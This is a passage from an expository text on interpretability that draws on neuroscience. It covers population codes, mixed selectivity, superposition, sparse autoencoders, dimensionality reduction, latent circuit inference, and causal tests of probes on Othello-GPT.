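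Real cells are noisy and their preferred directions are unevenly spread, so the population vector needs many cells to be accurate. In one experiment with movements in three dimensions, the vector computed from 224 tuned cells missed the true direction by about 16 degrees on average. With only 12 of those cells, drawn at random, the average error was about 30 degrees. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, extended the method to 475 cells.

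Each cell in these experiments has some relation to direction, but in other codes a unit can be essential even though its own activity is unrelated to the encoded quantity. Suppose s is either 1 or −1, and n is random noise between −10 and 10. One unit's activation is s + n and another's is n. The second unit has a flat tuning curve for s, and the first is nearly useless alone because the noise is much larger than the signal. But subtracting the second from the first gives s exactly. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, warn that some common ways of grouping cells miss information that the cells carry collectively, so researchers may wrongly conclude that a group of cells doesn't encode a variable.

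### Cells that respond to combinations

Many cells do not fit a neat tuning curve. Wang and colleagues report that some cells in the motor cortex prefer one direction while the animal prepares a movement and the opposite direction while it makes the movement. In others, the preferred direction changes with speed or posture. Researchers can add more variables to each cell's formula, but this makes the formulas more complicated without making them more general.

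Neuroscientists say a cell has mixed selectivity when it is jointly tuned to several variables. This can be useful even though it looks untidy, and Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made the best-known case for it in 2013.

In Othello, a disc belongs to the player to move if its colour matches that player's. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Suppose that one set of units represents c and another represents t, and a later unit has to tell from a weighted sum whether the disc belongs to the player to move. The sum

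w₁c + w₂t + k

should be positive if it does and negative if it doesn't. For the player's own discs, this requires both w₁ + w₂ + k and −w₁ − w₂ + k to be positive. Adding them shows that k must be positive. For the opponent's discs, w₁ − w₂ + k and −w₁ + w₂ + k must both be negative, so k must be negative. No choice of weights can do both.

One more unit solves the problem. Let u be 1 when the disc is black and Black is to move, and 0 otherwise. Then 4u − c − t − 1 equals 1 for the player's own discs and −1 for the opponent's. The extra unit's response to the combination must differ from the sum of its responses to c and t. A population with many different units of this kind lets later units compute many functions with weighted sums.

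Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect. They also estimated the dimensionality of the responses, roughly the number of independent ways in which the activity pattern varies. The dimensionality was high when the monkeys got the task right and collapsed when they made mistakes.

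When information is spread across many units, it is risky to discard the ones nobody can label. If a chess network has a unit that responds to open files in some positions and to pinned knights in others, the unit may be useful for the combinations it makes available to later layers. But strange behaviour is not evidence that a unit does anything useful, so researchers have to look at what the later layers do with its output.

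### The population as the unit of explanation

Results like these have led some neuroscientists to treat the population, and not the cell, as the basic unit of computation. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham described a trend towards such a "neural population doctrine" in 2019, and Ebitz and Hayden set the doctrine out in a 2021 review. They organise it around five concepts, all of which apply to the four cells above:

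- The state space has one axis for each cell, so the four firing rates at any moment are a point in four dimensions.
- As the direction of movement changes, the point moves around a ring. The ring is a simple example of a manifold, a curved surface or line that the activity stays close to.
- The ring lies in a flat, two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space.
- A coding dimension is a direction in the space along which one can read a variable. Subtracting the 180-degree cell's rate from the 0-degree cell's, for example, shows how far the movement points towards 0 degrees.
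- The dynamics are the rules by which the point moves over time.

The doctrine is hard to dispute as advice to record and analyse many cells together, but it is more controversial as a claim about what explains behaviour. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two views on this. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by specific cells and the signals they pass along their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, holds that populations of cells implement spaces of representations, and that cognition consists of movement within these spaces or transformations between them. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view and regard the identity of particular cells and connections as secondary.

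A good argument for their position is that it generalizes. If we replaced the four cells with 400 whose preferred directions were evenly spread, the ring would remain even though none of the original cells would. Similarly, unit 300 in one chess network may not have the same function as unit 300 in another trained from different random starting weights, so we would learn little about the second network from a unit-by-unit account of the first. If the activations in both networks are arranged in the same way, one description could cover both. Wang and colleagues also note that simple weighted sums reliably decode movement from the motor cortex even though the individual cells vary so much.

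The Sherringtonian view better explains what makes the state change. The ring shows which patterns of activity occur, but the connections between cells and their inputs determine which pattern comes next. Individual cells also matter in some animals. Jonas and Kording point out that damaging the fly's H1 neuron, or single neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, can markedly affect behaviour.

State-space descriptions can also mislead. Mark Churchland and colleagues found that the state of the motor cortex appears to rotate during a reach, though the arm doesn't. They took this as evidence that the cortex works as a dynamical system, in which each state gives rise to the next. According to Wang and colleagues, critics replied that the analysis would find rotation in any population whose cells fire in a sequence that depends on the movement. Later researchers tended to accept the criticism but still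 find that a dynamical system accounts for the activity better than tuning does.

*The geometry of cognition* (2026) treats single cells and populations as complementary levels, which seems right. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* explains that the cells' tuning curves jointly determine the shape that the population traces in state space. A claim about the shape is therefore also a claim about the cells. The levels are even easier to connect in an artificial network. If someone claims that a chess network represents the rook's arrival on h4 by a pattern across 200 units, anyone can follow the weights into and out of those units.

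### More features than units

In an artificial network, the counterpart of a coding dimension is a direction in the space of activations. Many interpretability researchers use the working hypothesis that networks represent features, such as "this square is under attack", as directions. To measure a feature, they multiply each activation by a weight and add the results, much as the population vector combines firing rates. In Leela's network, such a direction would usually involve many of the 768 numbers the network keeps for a square.

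A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small networks used superposition when features were sparse, meaning that few were active at once.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Let three features, A, B and C, point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the plane of the two units' activations. To read a feature, we measure how far the activation vector extends in that feature's direction and replace negative values with zero:

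- If only A is active at strength 1, we read 1 for A and 0 for B and C, which is correct.
- If A and B are both active at strength 1, we read 0.5 for each.
- If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and we read nothing at all.

The unit on the horizontal axis goes up by 1 for A and down by 0.5 for B or C. A researcher who looked only at this unit would see it respond to three things that might be unrelated.

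Interference is less severe in larger spaces. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.04. Ten other features active at strength 1 typically disturb a reading by about 0.11 in total, which is tolerable, but 500 disturb it by about 0.8, nearly as much as the feature being read contributes.

Superposition and mixed selectivity can both make a unit respond to several things. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units, and with enough units the network could give each feature its own. The extra unit in the Othello example had mixed selectivity, and it contributed something that no weighted sum of c and t could provide.

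To separate overlapping features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, d_m, usually many more than there are units. It then approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

with most of the strengths f equal to zero. If real features are sparse, there is some hope that the dictionary will consist of them.

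A good approximation with few active components doesn't guarantee this. Suppose A and B in the two-unit example almost always occur together. Their sum points at 60 degrees, and a dictionary with one component in that direction can reproduce it exactly. This takes only one active component where the true features need two, so training that rewards sparsity will favour the wrong dictionary.

Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how a related method has been used on brain recordings. In one case, it separated the responses of dopamine neurons into a component for an event's value and another for its salience, meaning how much it stands out. A person usually has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones.

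In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model activations, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. The rest could still be real, since each dictionary might have found a different part of a larger set. But a researcher who had trained only one dictionary would have been wrong to treat it as the definitive list of what the model represents.

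Ba suggests studying puzzles and games, whose rules narrow down the algorithms that a brain or a network might use. In chess, we also know what is on each square, so we can check whether a dictionary trained on a chess network has components for it. But nobody has a list of the strategic ideas that the network ought to contain, and an explanation of its strategy needs those most.

### What can be read out and what the system reads

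The experimenters added up the arrows in Georgopoulos's studies, so the 1988 paper describes a code by which a population of cells "could determine" the direction of a reach. This leaves open whether the spinal cord, or anything else in the monkey, performs that addition or an equivalent one.

Reaching in a new direction also requires different muscles, so cells that control muscles may appear tuned to direction. In a study that Wang and colleagues describe, monkeys made the same wrist movements while holding a handle in three postures, which separated the direction of movement from the muscles involved. Only about half of the cells kept a stable preferred direction.

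Even a variable that the population represents perfectly may have no effect on what happens next. Suppose all four cells in the example fire 5 spikes per second faster whenever the monkey is alert. An experimenter could read alertness from their total firing rate. But the extra contributions from opposite cells cancel, so the population vector stays the same. If the muscles depended on the cells only through that vector, alertness would not affect the movement.

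The motor cortex seems to use this kind of cancellation. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, a 2025 review, distinguishes "potent" dimensions of its activity, which drive movement, from "null" dimensions, which do not. Activity in the null dimensions lets an animal prepare a movement without starting it too early. An experimenter could correctly decode the planned movement from those dimensions, but would be wrong to conclude that the decoded activity was moving the arm at that moment.

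Behaviour can provide some evidence that an animal uses the information a population of cells carries. In the mouse experiments in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), the direction of the reward depended on the combination of an earlier cue and a later one. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region at the back of the brain, carried 86% less information about that combination when the mice turned the wrong way. This is consistent with the mice using the information to choose, but a lapse elsewhere in the brain could also have caused both the wrong turns and the loss of information. Only an intervention on the cells could distinguish these explanations.

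The same doubt applies to probes of chess networks. A probe of either the pattern network or the look-ahead network might detect whether the rook can mate on h4, because the pattern around Black's king usually occurs when the mate is available.

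## When dimensionality reduction explains and when it only summarises

Researchers who study whole populations of units usually replace the many activations with a few variables computed from them, which is called dimensionality reduction. The six signals that Jonas and Kording extracted from their microprocessor this way matched real features of the chip but didn't explain how it works. In other studies, a few variables have provided most of an explanation. The difference is mainly whether the system's output depends on the variables and whether we know how they affect one another, and less how much of the activity they reproduce.

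### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, the most common method, looks for the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose that two units have the activations (13, 8), (7, 2), (11, 4) and (9, 6) in four positions. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's average, here 10 and 5. This leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
2. Compute the covariance matrix. Its diagonal contains each unit's variance, which is 5 for both. The other entries contain their covariance, the average product of the two units' deviations, which is 4.
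3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. One is (1, 1), along which both units rise together. The other is (1, −1), along which one rises as the other falls.
4. Find the eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches these directions. They are 9 and 1, and they equal the variance of the data along each direction.
5. Keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues and describe each position by its coordinates along them.

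If we keep only the (1, 1) direction, we preserve 90% of the variance. But the positions (11, 4) and (9, 6) now both have coordinate zero, so we can no longer tell them apart.

Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues warn that principal component analysis captures every kind of variance, including noise. Cortical neurons that fire faster also tend to vary more, so they can dominate the components regardless of what they contribute to a task.

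### Counting dimensions

Researchers often want a single number for how many dimensions some activity has. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, use a common definition, the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, the answer is one for a share of 80%, two for 90% and three for 95%. The participation ratio avoids the need to choose a share:

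PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero one would give 1. The ratio therefore measures how evenly the variance is spread across the components.

Both measures count flat dimensions, which can be misleading when activity lies on a curve. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on a curve or surface. The embedding dimension is the number of flat dimensions it occupies. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because an angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat, and three or more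 if it is warped.

The activity of the four motor cortex cells in the population vector example traces a flat ring because their tuning curves are broad cosines. If each cell responded only to a narrow range of directions, distant directions would activate entirely different cells, and the ring would bend through many dimensions. De and Chaudhuri calculate that, for bell-shaped tuning curves, capturing 95% of the variance in such a ring takes roughly 0.44/σ components, where σ is the width of the curve as a fraction of the circle. That is about 6 components for a width of 27 degrees and about 22 for 7 degrees, even though a single angle determines all of the activity.

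The number of components needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that the cells encode. De and Chaudhuri find that with eight variables, even broad tuning requires more than 600,000 components. A layer that needs hundreds of principal components therefore does not necessarily represent hundreds of separate things.

Non-linear methods try to recover the curved surface, or neural manifold, directly, though neuroscientists also use that term loosely for almost any low-dimensional structure. Isomap, for example, links each activity pattern to the patterns most like it and measures distances along the links. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a study that applied a non-linear method to cells in the mouse thalamus that track head direction. The activity lay on a ring twisted like an elastic band, and the position on the ring matched the head's direction. According to Mitchell-Heggs and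 colleagues, the variables such methods produce are harder to interpret biologically because they are no longer weighted sums of individual neurons' activity.

Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population carries, while the embedding reflects how the system processes it. In the Othello example, the units for disc colour, c, and player to move, t, already determine whether the disc belongs to the player to move, so the extra unit u adds no information. But with u, the four possible activity patterns span three dimensions instead of lying in a plane, so a weighted sum can give the answer.

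### Large variance with no effect

Suppose 99% of the variance in a chess network's activations lies along one axis, which tracks how many pieces are left on the board. The remaining 1% lies along another axis, which tracks whether the rook can mate on h4. The two quantities vary independently, and the network's score for a knight sacrifice depends only on the mate. If we keep only the first principal component, we preserve 99% of the variance but lose all the information that determines the score. The participation ratio is 1.02, so the activity also looks almost one-dimensional by that measure.

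A network can work this way because a later layer can give a small signal a large weight. We can also change which signal is large without changing what the network does. Suppose each quantity has its own unit, and these units replace negative sums with zero. If we multiply the mate unit's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the unit's variance rises from 1 to 100 and it becomes the first principal component. Two networks that make the same choices for the same reasons can therefore have different principal components.

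The three Othello units are a less contrived example. If all four combinations of disc colour and player to move are equally common, the first two principal components of c, t and u account for about 97.5% of the variance. But no weighted sum of those two components indicates whether the disc belongs to the player to move. The part of u needed for that is in the remaining 2.5% or so.

### From a picture to a mechanism

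To explain a choice, researchers need to know how the retained variables produce it. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) started with dimensionality reduction and then looked for the mechanism. They showed two monkeys a field of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the dominant colour, and the monkey reported its decision by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue.

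Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit responses in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Most cells responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice. The researchers kept the first 12 principal components to reduce noise, then used regression to find four perpendicular axes in that 12-dimensional space, one for each variable.

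As a monkey gathered evidence, the activity moved gradually along the choice axis. Motion pushed the activity along the motion axis by similar amounts whether or not it was relevant. In one monkey, strong but irrelevant motion pushed the activity further than moderate, relevant motion did, even though only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice. This was hard to reconcile with the theory that the brain filters out irrelevant signals before they reach the prefrontal cortex. (The colour results from the other monkey were ambiguous.) But the axes did not show how the cortex ignored a signal that had reached it.

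To find a candidate mechanism, the researchers trained a recurrent network to give the right answer, without specifying how. The units in such a network feed back into one another, so its activity develops over time. The trained network's activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, and the researchers could examine its dynamics directly.

They first looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same when the motion and colour inputs are off. In each context, these points formed an approximate line. Activity anywhere else soon returned to the line, and the position along it recorded the evidence so far. Near a fixed point, a simple linear system describes the network well. In such a system, a brief input i eventually moves the activity along the line by

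s · i

where s is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, scaled here to have a product of 1 with a unit step along the line. The selection vector depends on the context.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the line runs along (1, 0). A pulse of motion pushes the activity by (1, 1), and a pulse of colour pushes it by (1, −1). The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context.

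| Context | Pulse | Movement along the line at first | Movement after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | 1 | 2 |
| Motion | Colour | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | Motion | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | Colour | 1 | 2 |

Each pulse initially moves the activity one step along the line. As the activity settles, the network's connections double the effect of the relevant pulse and cancel that of the irrelevant one. Mante and colleagues found this pattern in the trained network. A snapshot taken just after the pulse would not have shown which signal the network would use.

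This account meets Woodward's requirement, since it implies what would happen if an input pointed in another direction or arrived in the other context. It is convincing for the trained network, because the linear approximation closely matched the full network's responses to pulses, but it is only a hypothesis for the monkeys. In the monkeys, unlike in the network, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later found that two kinds of model fitted prefrontal recordings equally well, one in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics and one in which it slightly changed the inputs.

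### A small circuit inside a larger network

The selection vector describes how activity moves, but it does not show which connections make it move that way. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a form of dimensionality reduction in which the retained variables are the nodes of a small circuit:

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

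y = Qx

Here x is the activity of the nodes, u the task inputs, w_rec the connections between nodes, and w_in the connections from the inputs to the nodes. The function f replaces negative values with zero. The vector y is the activity of the large network, and each column of Q is the pattern across that network that corresponds to one node. The fitting procedure also requires the small circuit to perform the task.

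Langdon and Engel trained a 50-unit recurrent network on the same kind of task and fitted an eight-node circuit to it. Two nodes represented the contexts, four represented the stimuli (left motion, right motion, red and green), and two represented the choices. The circuit reproduced the network's activity on new data with an r² of 0.96. Its connections were also easy to understand. Each stimulus node excited the matching choice node, while the motion context node inhibited the two colour nodes and the colour context node inhibited the two motion nodes.

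A good fit does not guarantee that the network contains this circuit, so Langdon and Engel checked it in two ways. The fitting procedure had used the large network's activity and outputs but not its weights. If the circuit is real, QᵀWQ, where W is the large network's recurrent weight matrix, should approximately equal w_rec. The correlation between the two was 0.89.

They also used Q to translate a change in one connection of the small circuit into a coordinated change across the large network's weights. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion context node to the colour nodes in the small circuit, colour began to influence its choices in the motion context. The corresponding change in the large network had a similar effect. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right choice node reduced right choices in the colour context in both the small circuit and the large network.

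Langdon and Engel then compared the latent circuit's motion axis with that of a linear decoder, which they had trained to read the direction and strength of motion from the large network's activity. On the decoder's axis, motion appeared about as strongly when it was irrelevant as when it was relevant. On the latent circuit's axis, the network suppressed irrelevant motion. Pushing the activity along the latent circuit's axis shifted the network's choices, but a push of the same size along the decoder's axis hardly changed them. The decoder's axis carried accurate information about motion but had little influence on what the network did.

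This may explain why Mante and colleagues saw so little suppression in the monkeys. Langdon and Engel fitted latent circuits to the same recordings and found axes on which the irrelevant signals were clearly weaker. When they removed the connections between the nodes and refitted the model, the new axes showed much less suppression, as in the earlier analysis. The signals were also less suppressed when the monkeys made mistakes, which fits the idea that suppression helps them choose correctly. The latent circuits' axes accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey and 7% in the other, so an analyst who judged them by variance alone would have rejected them.

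The two accounts are compatible for the artificial networks. Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks and regard it as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The question remains open for the brain, because nobody has pushed the monkeys' activity along the competing axes. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* says that early filtering of irrelevant evidence is still debated, with several studies on each side. It also notes that a large change in an input between contexts affects decisions only to the extent that it lines up with the recurrent dynamics.

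### Whether the dimensions belong to the system or the analysis

In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) separates two views that neuroscientists often leave implicit. The weak principle is that dimensionality reduction is a useful tool for making sense of complicated data. The strong principle is that the low-dimensional signal is what the neural circuit computes with, and the individual neurons are a noisy way of implementing it. On the strong view, a neuron that fires before a mouse turns left does so because it contributes to the population's trajectory for turning left.

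The number of dimensions is an unreliable way to decide between these views because it depends heavily on how we record and process the data. Humphries demonstrates this with recordings of 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. He needed more dimensions as he divided the recording into shorter time steps, because neurons whose activity rises together over a second may not fire together within a few milliseconds.

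He also shows how one result can support both high-dimensional and low-dimensional interpretations. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance that the neurons reliably shared. They interpreted this as high-dimensional, but 128 is only about 1% of the maximum possible number of components. The true number could be lower, because they used a linear method and the activity may lie on a curved surface. It could also be higher, because they took only two images per second and would have missed faster differences between neurons.

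The number of dimensions an analysis finds also depends on how much data it uses. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings from the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. They found up to 9 shared dimensions in sets of 20 neurons and up to 22 in sets of 80. The strongest dimensions hardly changed as they added neurons, and the first alone held over 60% of the shared variance, so small recordings can still be useful, though the strongest dimensions may not be the ones that matter for behaviour.

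Researchers studying a chess network have to choose which positions to give it, even though they can record every unit and a single pass has no time steps to choose between. If they use only openings, the activations may vary in fewer ways than they would over whole games, and a direction that matters only in endgames may hardly appear.

Some apparent structure comes from smoothness alone. If the activity of 1,000 units drifts at random, each independently, the first two principal components of a long recording will hold about 61% and 15% of the variance. Over time, they will trace half a cycle and a full cycle of a cosine wave, and plotting one against the other will give an arc. This happens because activity is similar at nearby moments, and slow waves best capture that similarity. Maxwell Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations" in 2023 because they can appear in data that contain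 no oscillation. A plot of a chess network's activations over one game would probably show similar curves even if the network were untrained, because consecutive positions differ by only one move.

In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a way to check for such artefacts. Researchers generate artificial data that has the same correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions as the real data but is otherwise random. If a pattern appears just as strongly in the artificial data, those correlations are enough to account for it. By this test, the rotations that Churchland and colleagues reported in the motor cortex were more than a by-product of the correlations.

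A pattern can pass this test and still have no influence on behaviour. Humphries therefore argues that, without causal experiments, even recording every neuron in a brain could not settle whether the strong principle is true. He describes one such experiment in the leech, which can either swim or crawl in response to the same stimulation. Briggman and colleagues found neurons whose activity differed strongly between the two responses, but stimulating or inhibiting them did not change which one occurred. They then manipulated a different neuron, which contributed most to separating the two responses in the low-dimensional activity. Inhibiting it favoured swimming and exciting it favoured crawling. Humphries cautions that even such results are hard to interpret, since manipulating one group of cells can disturb cells elsewhere.

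### Asking an animal to leave the measured space

Brain–computer interfaces offer a different kind of causal test. The experimenter decides how recorded activity moves a cursor, then changes the rule to see which patterns of activity the animal can produce.

Suppose that an animal moves a cursor with the activity of two neurons, which always rises and falls together. If their combined activity moves the cursor to the right, the experimenter can reverse the direction, and the animal can adapt by using its existing patterns differently. But if the cursor depends on the difference between the neurons, the animal has to produce patterns that it has never shown. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues published an experiment of this kind with monkeys. According to Humphries, they recorded about 90 units in the motor cortex and needed an average of 10 dimensions to capture their joint activity.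 The monkeys learned new rules for controlling the cursor faster, and controlled it more accurately, when the rules relied on patterns within those dimensions than when they required patterns outside them.

An arbitrary choice of time step would not by itself make a cursor harder to control, so this result supports the view that the measured space reflects something about the brain. Matthew Golub and colleagues later found that when monkeys learned a new rule within the space, their patterns stayed the same. The animals had apparently learned to use existing patterns for different directions. The limits are not permanent, however, as Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could develop new patterns with several days of practice.

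In 2025, Oby and colleagues tested the order in which the patterns occur. They challenged monkeys to reverse the natural sequence of their neural activity, among other unnatural time courses, and the monkeys could not. This is good evidence that smoothness is not the whole explanation, because a sequence is as smooth backwards as forwards. Connections within the motor cortex, or between it and other areas, probably make some sequences much easier to produce than others.

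These experiments show that activity is constrained, which is part of the strong principle. They do not show what the low-dimensional variables represent or how the brain computes them. We could find that a monkey is unable to reverse a sequence of activity without knowing what the sequence is for.

### When a few variables are enough

A two-axis plot of a chess network's activations might show knight sacrifices in one cluster and quiet moves in another. Either the look-ahead network or the pattern network could produce this plot. To turn it into an explanation, we would first have to show that activity along the axes affects the move. Shifting the activations along the axes should change the move scores as the explanation predicts, and changing the activity the plot leaves out, by amounts that occur in real positions, should make little difference. This second test is needed because both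 plotted variables may influence the choice while a third, with much less variance, determines which move is chosen.

We would also need to know how the network computes the variables from the position and how they lead to the scores. This account has to be self-contained, meaning that the retained variables and the inputs should be enough to determine what the retained variables do next. Langdon and Engel's circuit approximately meets this condition. If a discarded signal about the rook's path to h4 changes a retained variable two layers later, the account omits part of the computation, however accurately it describes each layer.

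Finally, the account should hold under reasonable changes to the analysis and in every kind of position it claims to cover. An account that works only in middlegames with exposed kings can still explain the moves in those positions.

A few variables explain a network's choices when its computation depends mainly on those variables. Some networks' computations may not depend mainly on any small set of variables. No particular share of the variance is necessary or sufficient for an explanation.

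## Testing whether the network uses what the explanation describes

An explanation may predict every move correctly and still be wrong about how the network chooses, as the look-ahead and pattern networks show. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what causes the network's output. To test faithfulness, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

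### Faithful, plausible and predictive explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Its example is a language system with a component that writes a justification for each output. Because the component learns from justifications that people wrote, its text may sound right without matching the system's computation. In the knight puzzle, "it saw the mate on h4" is plausible for both the look-ahead network and the pattern network but true only of the first. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal decisions depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that persuasion is a goal of whoever gives the explanation and should not count as a property of the explanation.

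A popular method called LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one in question. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, whatever happens inside them. LIME's inventors presented this as an advantage because it lets the method work on any network. But it also means that even a perfect predictive fit is no evidence about a network's internal causes.

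### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Much of the work on testing explanations of game-playing networks concerns Othello-GPT, a small language model. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, an eight-layer transformer, to continue lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules.

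The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training data favoured legal moves over illegal ones but not good moves over bad ones. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

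One explanation is that the network works out what is on the board and uses this to find the legal moves. Another is that it relies on a long list of correlations between moves. Li and colleagues first trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

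The probes showed that the activations contained the board but not that the network used it. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, for example black instead of white on E6. They then compared the network's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have led to the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second set is especially hard to explain by correlations between moves, because no training game reached those boards.

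### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, and the probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes for black and white were only about 75% accurate.

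The earlier example with disc colour and player to move explains the difference. No weighted sum of those two variables can indicate who owns a disc, and for the same reason no weighted sum of ownership and player to move can indicate the disc's colour. A non-linear probe can compute the colour from ownership and player to move, even though the network may never have computed it. This is a general risk with powerful probes.

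Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. Pushing a square from "yours" towards "mine" left an average of 0.10 errors, and pushing it towards "empty" left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 for the unedited network on both tests. Li and colleagues' method had left 0.12 errors, which is barely worse than 0.10, so we could not have chosen between the two descriptions from these interventions alone. The linear description is more useful because it makes the variables easier to trace. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer record which squares players have used, and that the resulting vectors point largely away from the "empty" directions. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

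The board does not account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which should not happen if the network always derived legal moves from the board. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so they suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses some of them together. When few squares are empty, for instance, the network may only need to check whether an empty square has certain neighbours.

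### A board that a probe can read but the network does not use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, including some with only one layer. Even the smallest chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer one, where the probes got 91% of squares right. But when the researchers edited the one-layer network's internal representation of the board, its move scores did not change as they should have if it were using that information.

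Hazineh and colleagues similarly found that changing the eight-layer network's representation of the board at a single middle layer was often effective, particularly early in the game. Changing it at either of the last two layers had no apparent effect, although probes classified more than 99% of the squares correctly there. They think the network has already used the board representation by then.

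After the last layer, the network computes each move's score as a weighted sum of the activations. A move's legality depends on a combination of squares, such as an empty square next to an opponent's disc with one of the player's own behind it, and a weighted sum of the separate squares can't detect that combination. If the network detects such combinations, it must do so by the end of the last layer. A one-layer network would have to do this within its only layer, so it might use the board there even though the copy a probe finds afterwards has no effect. A claim that a network uses a variable therefore needs to specify where it does so.

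### Rules for individual units

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe how Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves. They trained a decision tree for each unit to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move had flipped. Each tree makes its prediction through a series of up to four yes-or-no questions. The researchers extracted rules from the trees, such as "active if C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units.

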